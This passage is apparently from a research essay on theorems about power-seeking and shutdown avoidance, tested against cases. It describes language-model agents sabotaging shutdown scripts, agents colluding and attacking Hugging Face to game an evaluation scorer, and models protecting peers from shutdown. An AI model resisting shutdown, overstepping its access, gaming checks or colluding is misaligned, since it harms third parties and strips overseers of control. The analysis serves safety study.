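The symbol **1** equals 1 when the agent is in the recurrent state and 0 otherwise. Shutting down earns γ times the shutdown state's reward, while going to the recurrent state and revisiting it earns at least γ times that state's reward times V. If V is above 1 and shutting down is still better, the shutdown state must have the higher reward. After the swap, the recurrent state has that higher reward and the agent can collect it more than once, so staying on is better.

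If the robot can enter a room on the next step and stay there, V is 1/(1−γ), which is above 1 for any positive γ. If it needs ten steps to get there, V is γ⁹/(1−γ), which is above 1 only when γ is above about 0.82. As γ approaches 1, every recurrent state the robot can reach meets the condition.

#### What the assumptions contribute

In the earlier models, the robot collects the reward for Off at every step. Here it collects that reward once and then gets nothing, which makes shutdown much less attractive. Suppose the rewards for Off and the three rooms are 10, 5, 2 and 1 in some order, γ is 0.95, and the robot can enter any room in one step. Staying in a room forever is then worth 20 times its one-step reward. Staying on is better in all 24 arrangements, even those where Off has the reward of 10. If the robot collected the reward for Off at every step, staying on would be better in only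 18.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, one of the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax. If we subtract 11 from each of these four rewards, they become −1, −6, −9 and −10. The robot now receives a negative reward at every step it stays on, so all 24 arrangements favour shutdown. The subtraction doesn't affect the training data, and it wouldn't change the choice if every state gave rewards for ever.

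Step 3 seems to need a further condition. Suppose an unlocked door leads from the laboratory to the office, but the robot never used it in training. Moving a large reward to the kitchen could then make going through the door the best action in the laboratory, so the new goal would no longer fit the robot's training behaviour. Theorem 2 assumes that the robot can't get back from the new situation to its training states, but this problem arises because the robot can get from its training states to the new situation. The problem disappears if the robot couldn't have reached the office during training, or if we judge its behaviour only against alternatives that stay within the training data.

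The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. The model gives every state its own reward, so what the robot learned in the laboratory does not affect how it values unfamiliar states. Even if it accepted shutdown a thousand times in the laboratory, its goal could assign any reward to being shut down in the office.

Real networks generalise from what they have seen. In CoinRun, for example, the trained agent went to the end of new levels. If each unseen state can have any reward, countless reward functions fit the training data, and most of them give the agent no particular reason to go there. Something about the network or its training therefore favoured that goal over the others. The same kind of bias could lead a robot to accept shutdown everywhere or to resist it everywhere, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

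### Whether the agent wants reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner himself makes the main objection to reading these results as predictions about trained agents. He argues that reward shapes an agent's network and needn't become what the agent wants. Even a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning may therefore not try to get as much reward as possible, though many people expect it to.

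He later specified that he had policy-gradient methods in mind, which adjust a network directly to make some actions more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the update after action a in state s is

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid s).$$

Here w stands for the network's weights, α for the size of the update and G for the total reward that followed. If G is large and positive, the update makes the same action more likely in similar states. Reward only multiplies the change, and the formula does not require the network to represent reward or to prefer it.

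Turner's example is a robot that learns to put away trash because a person presses a reward button whenever it does so. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening whatever led it to put the trash away, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The robot wasn't acting in order to get the button pressed, so the updates don't strengthen any such habit. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then put away less trash.

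Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness above everything else.

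This objection applies strongly to the theorems about optimal policies, because they treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In a post about his later paper with Tadepalli, Turner wrote that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* makes this mistake "super strongly" and that the later paper makes it "less hard". He also called the focus on optimal policies a red herring.

The objection gives little reassurance about power-seeking, because an agent that doesn't care about reward may still seek power for other ends. Turner's explanation of why the robot would leave the button alone is a case of instrumental convergence, since an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button to protect its values.

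The argument is also weaker for language models. Turner noted at the time that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning starts. The model may have read a great deal about reward before its first reinforcement learning update, so the updates could strengthen thoughts about reward that the trash robot never had. Even so, a model that finds an unintended way to pass its tests doesn't by itself refute Turner. By his definition, an agent optimises reward only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

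#### The reply from retargetability

Theorem 3.6 applies whether or not the agent wants reward. For a trained agent, θ is an input to the training process, and f gives the probability that the resulting policy leads to each set of outcomes. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between optimisation during training and the optimisation an agent carries out through its actions. It points out that only the second kind continues after training ends. An agent that keeps learning does both at once.

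Suppose a training process produces agents that fetch the key, and swapping two weights in the reward function makes it produce agents that fetch the sword. The process is then retargetable between these outcomes, whether the agents care about reward, swords or shiny objects. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities.

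This is a good reply for outcomes the agent can encounter in training. It is less helpful for the cases people worry about most, in which an agent has its first opportunity to resist shutdown. Swapping the training reward affects the agent's choice there only through what the network learned and how it generalises.

The assumption that training is retargetable over choices such as whether to accept shutdown is untested. Suppose one reward function produces an agent that would accept shutdown after deployment. The theorem applies only if a permuted version of that function produces an agent that would resist, and it gives a majority greater than one to one only if several distinct versions do. Turner and Tadepalli call it speculation that highly capable agents may pursue internal goals and that different rewards would train different goals into them. Krakovna and Kramar do not need to vary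 the training reward, but they must assume that the learned goal is drawn at random from the set of goals compatible with training.

### Testing the theorems by training agents

Turner and Tadepalli support their claims with proofs and published game scores, and Clark describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as "analytic, not experimental". Harris and Suo ran simulations, but they computed optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards. Their mazes therefore show which positions are valuable to an optimal agent, but not whether training produces agents that seek them.

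An experiment on theorem 3.6 would have to retrain the agent for each reward function. In an environment with one shutdown state and three rooms, there are 24 ways to arrange four different rewards. Training 50 agents on each arrangement would take 1,200 runs, which is feasible in a small gridworld. The researchers would then count the arrangements under which most agents avoid shutdown and compare that number with the 18 that the three-to-one bound implies when there are no ties. At least one version should give the shutdown reward at every step, so that a strong result can't simply come from giving it only once. Repeating the experiment with an algorithm that explores badly would test the claim about DQN, since the arrangement of rewards should then make much less difference.

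Testing Krakovna and Kramar's assumption requires a different experiment, in which the training reward stays fixed. Researchers could train one group of agents to accept shutdown in some environments, train another group that never encounters shutdown, and then let both groups accept or avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar environment. If training picks at random among all compatible goals, the two groups should avoid shutdown equally often. If the first group accepts it more often, what those agents learned about shutdown has carried over, and the count of compatible goals poorly predicts their behavior.

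Clark reports a pre-registered test of a related question, whether current AI systems can derive his argument about human override from its premises alone. A system could pass that test without acting on the argument. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

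## Judging whether a deployed system fits the model

The theorems apply to agents whose states, choices and goals a modeller has written down. Before applying them to a deployed system, an analyst must check how well the system matches that description. One example is a language-model agent, a model such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's o3 that reads and writes text and can run commands on a computer. Its memory consists of the transcript of its session and any files it saves. The analyst can check the most important assumptions from earlier sections by asking five questions about this agent.

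| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| What are its states, observations and actions? | Which outcomes to count, and whether the agent chooses between outcomes or lotteries |
| Does it pursue a stable goal over outcomes? | Whether a count of such goals has any bearing on its behaviour |
| How long is its horizon? | Whether later options can outweigh an immediate reward |
| Does it face an irreversible choice? | Whether one action closes off what another leaves open |
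| Is shutdown a loss to its goal? | Whether this agent, rather than most agents, has a reason to resist |

### A shutdown test and its reanalysis

Most of these questions can be answered for a simple test from 2025. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. The model had to keep running a command to get the next problem until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down, so a model that carried on as instructed would lose its chance to submit. Palisade reported that o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted less often.

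Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, varying the instructions and the timing of the shutdown. Most conditions had 1,000 episodes.

| Condition | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and say to comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
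| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 percent is less dramatic than it looks because the team counted any action other than calling the command immediately as non-compliance, even saving work or trying to submit early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The models o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of the test with clarified instructions and all 500 of the test with the later shutdown.

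Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance. Palisade's wording also worked less well than Google's when Google's team tested it in their own environment. So the perfect scores apply only to the specific wording and environment tested. Even there, zero failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

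### What the agent sees and can do

The agent observes its instructions, its own earlier output and whatever its tools return. Its actions are the messages it writes and the commands it runs. It can't see some things that matter, such as who will use its answers or whether the situation is a test, so the natural model is a POMDP. In its written reasoning, Gemini often considered that the setup might be a trick, or that the real puzzle might be to finish the maths despite the shutdown message. The test doesn't show whether Gemini updates its beliefs about these possibilities as an optimal agent would.

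The list of actions can be harder to draw up than it looks from the interface. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

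Turner argued that engineers determine the model when they choose an agent's inputs and outputs, but this holds only if the interface works as they believe it does. For example, an analyst who had listed only the actions that OpenAI meant to allow would have missed that the agent could write to other agents.

The incident also blurred the difference between running and being off, because some agents set up automatic signals that sent information to the others after their own runs had ended. An agent that can arrange such effects in advance loses less by being switched off than the coffee robot does.

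### Whether the agent has a stable goal

Much of the agent's goal comes from its prompt, so the goal is unlikely to stay the same between sessions. One change in the prompt's wording raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 84 percent. People who discussed the results disagreed about how much this matters.

One of the Google researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought narrow reasoning and instruction-following were enough to explain the results.

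A critic replied that a system can be dangerous without a lasting goal. If it concludes in every session that staying on helps with its current task, it will consistently avoid shutdown even though its goals keep changing. The theorems support this point, since they compare many different goals and don't require any agent to keep the same goal across sessions.

The theorems leave the goal open, but the person who writes the prompt can choose it. The Google researcher argued that this person can also add constraints and say that they take precedence over the task. A goal that puts accepting shutdown first may be in the minority within its orbit, but that hardly matters if a designer can reliably give the agent that goal. The critic doubted that anyone could write constraints against every harmful means an agent might find. Google found that one such constraint worked in one environment, which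 doesn't establish that designers will think of all the constraints they need.

An agent may also object to certain actions whatever their consequences. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it, so the overall tendency to seek power could survive. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to language models, because developers train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

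Thorstad thinks this training makes a large difference. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds, although nothing in the stated aim ruled the plan out. Thorstad concludes that such models are less likely to carry out a badly specified goal literally.

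Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical but joined in anyway, though at least one agent declined to take part. An agent that can give the right moral answer may therefore still take a harmful action when it helps with its task, which limits what the GPT-4o conversation can show.

### Horizon, irreversibility and loss

Several theorems about avoiding shutdown assume a farsighted agent, but an agent need not be farsighted to resist in the shutdown test. Suppose submitting the answers gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. If the agent resists, it has a probability q of submitting two steps later, so resisting is worth qγ² and complying is worth 0. Resisting is therefore better for any positive q and γ, even for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes.

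This agent loses nothing if it is shut down after the answers are in. Gemini's perfect compliance in that condition is consistent with LeCun's remark about the robot that has delivered its coffee. The agent has a reason to stay on only while it has unfinished work, so a system that always has another task waiting would always have such a reason.

Agents in the July evaluation worked for days. Some recruited others that had little budget left and asked them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the group information. In a finite-horizon model, these recruits would also have the least to lose, because an agent near the end of its budget has few later options to protect.

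Whether shutdown is irreversible depends on what the agent's goal is. Gemini sometimes tried to save its results before the machine shut down, which makes sense if someone might read them later. Switching off one session also leaves the model intact, and it may be running in thousands of others. Bostrom made the same qualification about software that can copy itself. The condition in which a newer model would replace Gemini is closest to the terminal state in the theorems. Gemini complied there too, although it may not have believed the threat.

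### Ambiguous instructions or self-preservation

Google's team concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. To see how this could work, suppose an agent's only goal is to do what the user wants, and it believes with probability p that the user cares more about the maths than about the shutdown. If it gets a reward of 1 for choosing what the user prefers and 0 otherwise, resisting is worth p and complying is worth 1 − p, so it resists when p is above 1/2. Adding a sentence that gives the shutdown instruction priority can lower p below 1/2 and make the agent comply, even though its goal is unchanged and it never valued its own survival.

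Someone who worked on Palisade's tests later agreed that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete the task, not from a general motive to survive. That is only partly reassuring, because Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only for the sake of its task. Google's team described the results as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which an agent does harm that neither it nor the user intended.

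The results count against a strong preference for survival as an end in itself. If such a preference made Gemini resist in even 1 percent of episodes, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. Gemini could still have a milder preference, or one that appears only when it treats the threat as real. Results from InstrumentalEval (2025), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, are similarly hard to interpret, because a high score is weak evidence of self-preservation unless the instructions made clear which goal took priority.

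An MDP that rewards submitting the answers predicts resistance to shutdown before submission and indifference to it afterwards. That prediction comes from one particular goal, so the theorems about most goals add little. If the only possible endings are submitting the answers and being shut down without submitting them, as many goals favor one ending as the other. The theorems are therefore consistent with the resistance but don't predict it, and they don't explain why one sentence raised compliance by 77 points.

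### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Suppose a system does match the models and does avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that this is still a long way from seeking to disempower humanity. He separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control over its future.

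The argument for an existential catastrophe depends on the third claim. The first is much easier to establish, but it doesn't imply the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

He calls his objection to Turner and colleagues "premise shifting". Their results about shutdown would help answer someone who says we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over. But that answer assumes the AI is already trying to take over, which the third claim is supposed to give a reason to expect.

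One way to fill the gap is to argue that an agent will take resources to keep its options open and stop people from closing them. Thorstad replies that valuing options is different from valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. A second way is to argue that the agent seeks power by definition because it moves to states with more POWER, but an agent that wants to save the whales would do that too.

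This objection is correct about what the theorems imply. Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture about agents gathering resources at others' expense. Sharadin (2024) is sceptical for a different reason. He considers two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal and argues that either one undermines the worrying conclusions.

Still, an agent can do serious harm without meeting the very high bar of the third claim, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. Avoiding shutdown is also a problem in itself, because it removes one way of correcting other mistakes. An analyst who finds that a system resists shutdown has found a safety problem, but needs separate evidence before concluding that the system would try to disempower people.

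### Whether disempowering people keeps options open

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea with a superintelligent agent with random desires. The agent's desires assign a value to every way the world could be, including what the agent itself chooses. Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected value, that its possible values are distributed symmetrically around that expected value, and that learning how much the agent values one world reveals nothing about how much it values the others.

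With only two one-off options, each is equally likely to be better. The same was true in the pixel environment when goals could reward actions as well as images.

With three or more options, a bias appears. If the values are also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the agent's expected utility for act A has standard deviation

$$\sigma_A=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to world W. An act with one certain result has the largest spread, so it is more often the best of the group (and more often the worst). For example, let one act have a certain result while two others are coin tosses between separate pairs of results. The certain act is best with probability 0.37, and each coin toss with probability 0.32. Gallow doubts that this bias makes an attack on humanity more likely, because the agent can't be sure how people would respond.

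Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. If an agent can either take today's prize or wait and choose one of four later prizes, and the values of the prizes are independent and identically distributed, today's prize is the best of the five only a fifth of the time, so the agent usually waits. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow gives two reasons not to infer that the agent would remove people.

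One is that a world without people might offer fewer choices, because the presence of other agents forces an agent to make decisions. The other is that a bias towards acts that might lead to more choices differs from a bias towards acts that guarantee them. His example is a game of Russian roulette in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again.

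The effect appears even if the game has at most two rounds. The game then has five possible endings, counting death in the first round and death in the second separately. If the endings have independent, normally distributed values, playing the first round is best for about 64 percent of goals. With only one round, the figure would be 50 percent, so having more possible choices makes the agent more willing to risk its life.

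The game shows that favouring choices does not always mean favouring survival. It is less useful as a guide to real shutdown, because the safe option keeps the agent alive but ends the choices that the model counts. Outside such a game, staying alive usually leaves further choices open.

The point about other people also depends on what counts as a choice. Someone who asks an agent a hundred questions gives it a hundred decisions, but may not increase its control over anything it cares about. Gallow counts these decisions because his agent can have desires about its own choices. If a goal concerns only the rest of the world, it matters more whether people widen or narrow the set of results the agent can bring about. They can widen it by trading with the agent or narrow it by switching the agent off, and no general theorem can establish which effect is larger.

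Gallow's analysis supports one convergent goal from Bostrom's list, goal preservation, at least in simple cases. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose a. If the values of the three resulting worlds are independent and identically distributed, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the more general claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. For a language-model agent, whose prompt can change its goal at any time, evidence about whether it resists such changes would be more useful than either argument.

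### When power fails to rank the options

An agent rarely faces a choice in which one option offers everything the other does and more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one the agent is more likely to choose when nothing is known about the agent's goals.

The proof compares two kinds of power. With three possible outcomes, they work as follows:

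- **Protection.** The agent can rule out one outcome of its choice. Each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2.
- **Promotion.** The agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5. Each of the other two then has a probability of 1/5.

Suppose the agent's goal assigns values of 0, 5 and 10 to three outcomes. Protection lets the agent rule out the 0, for an expected value of 7.5, while promoting the 10 gives 7. If the values are 0, 1 and 10, protection gives 5.5 and promotion gives 6.2. Permuting the values among the outcomes doesn't change these results, because the agent can rule out or promote any outcome. Protection is therefore better for all six permutations of the first set of values, and promotion for all six of the second.

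An agent choosing between protection from a few bad outcomes and a better chance of a few good ones will prefer protection if it finds most outcomes acceptable, and the better chance if it is hard to please. To predict its choice, an analyst needs to know how the values it assigns to outcomes are spaced. If each outcome's value is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, protection is better for two thirds of goals, but a different distribution could reverse that majority.

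Suppose a language-model agent can use its last hour either to make backups, which protect against losing its work, or to run more experiments, which improve the chance of an excellent result. Calling the agent power-seeking doesn't let us predict which it will choose, because both options increase its power to achieve something.

The prediction is much stronger when one option offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal. Because expected utility changes continuously, near-absolute power is almost as good.

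The agent still has to weigh the risk of trying. On a scale where its best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success is greater than the value of not trying. An agent that expects 0.9 without trying should refuse an attempt with an 80 percent chance of success, while one that expects 0.1 should accept a 20 percent chance. Tarsney therefore expects his result to be less informative in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody comes close to absolute power and trying to get it is risky.

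An agent can have absolute power without disempowering anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any toppings by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. They no longer all have this power once they want different toppings and stop deferring, which is the situation that worries people about AI.

No agent in the evidence discussed here could have gained near-absolute power over the world. But the definition covers only the outcomes that matter to the agent's goal, which can be narrow. An agent whose goal depends only on its evaluation score would have nearly absolute power in this sense if it controlled the scorer.

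### An attack to learn about the scorer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to get that kind of control. Many had received tasks that the designers had unintentionally made impossible. They began looking for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and Wijk and colleagues found that the attack grew out of this effort. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

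The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they didn't use this method. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. They were acting on a false belief about a hidden part of the environment, which a fully observable MDP would not have represented.

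Parts of the theory fit this behaviour well. An agent with an impossible task can expect to gain nothing by working honestly, so v is close to 0 and even a small chance of deceiving the scorer is worth taking. Information is useful for many goals in a POMDP, and agents with many different tasks ended up seeking the same information. But these predictions assume that the agents cared about passing and gave little weight to the harm they caused. The theorems don't supply that assumption, so they are consistent with the attack but didn't predict it.

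The agents' goals also varied less than their tasks did. All of them were trying to pass the same evaluation, so their use of the same method is weak evidence about what agents with unrelated goals would do.

Their cooperation is harder to explain. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined the attack soon after it began. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, which is the opposite of keeping one's options open. A recruiter told one of them that its score was already lost. If so, an agent that cared only about its own score would lose nothing by helping the group, but it would have no reason to help either. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers" and believed the research would be broadly useful. The single-agent theorems don't cover such an inclination.

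In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A commenter on a copy of the post proposed a simpler reading, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. This reading, which is instrumental convergence in its narrow form, explains the interest in the scorer better than it explains why some agents sacrificed their own tasks.

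The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable, and they couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it remains unclear whether the agents under investigation had learned to value passing evaluations in general or were taking the goal in their prompts too far.

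### Models that protect other models

In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers call this "peer preservation". The behavior was more common when a model had information that the scenario included other models.

The researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human writing that people protect those they care about, including strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also raised the possibility of something like solidarity among AI systems. None of these explanations requires the model to gain anything for its own task.

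The theorems predict peer preservation only if keeping the other model running leads to better outcomes under the agent's goal. Researchers could test this by varying whether the threatened model can help with the task. If protection depended on whether it could help, this would be another case of instrumental reasoning. If models protected peers that couldn't help just as often, the explanation would have to be what the models had learned to value.
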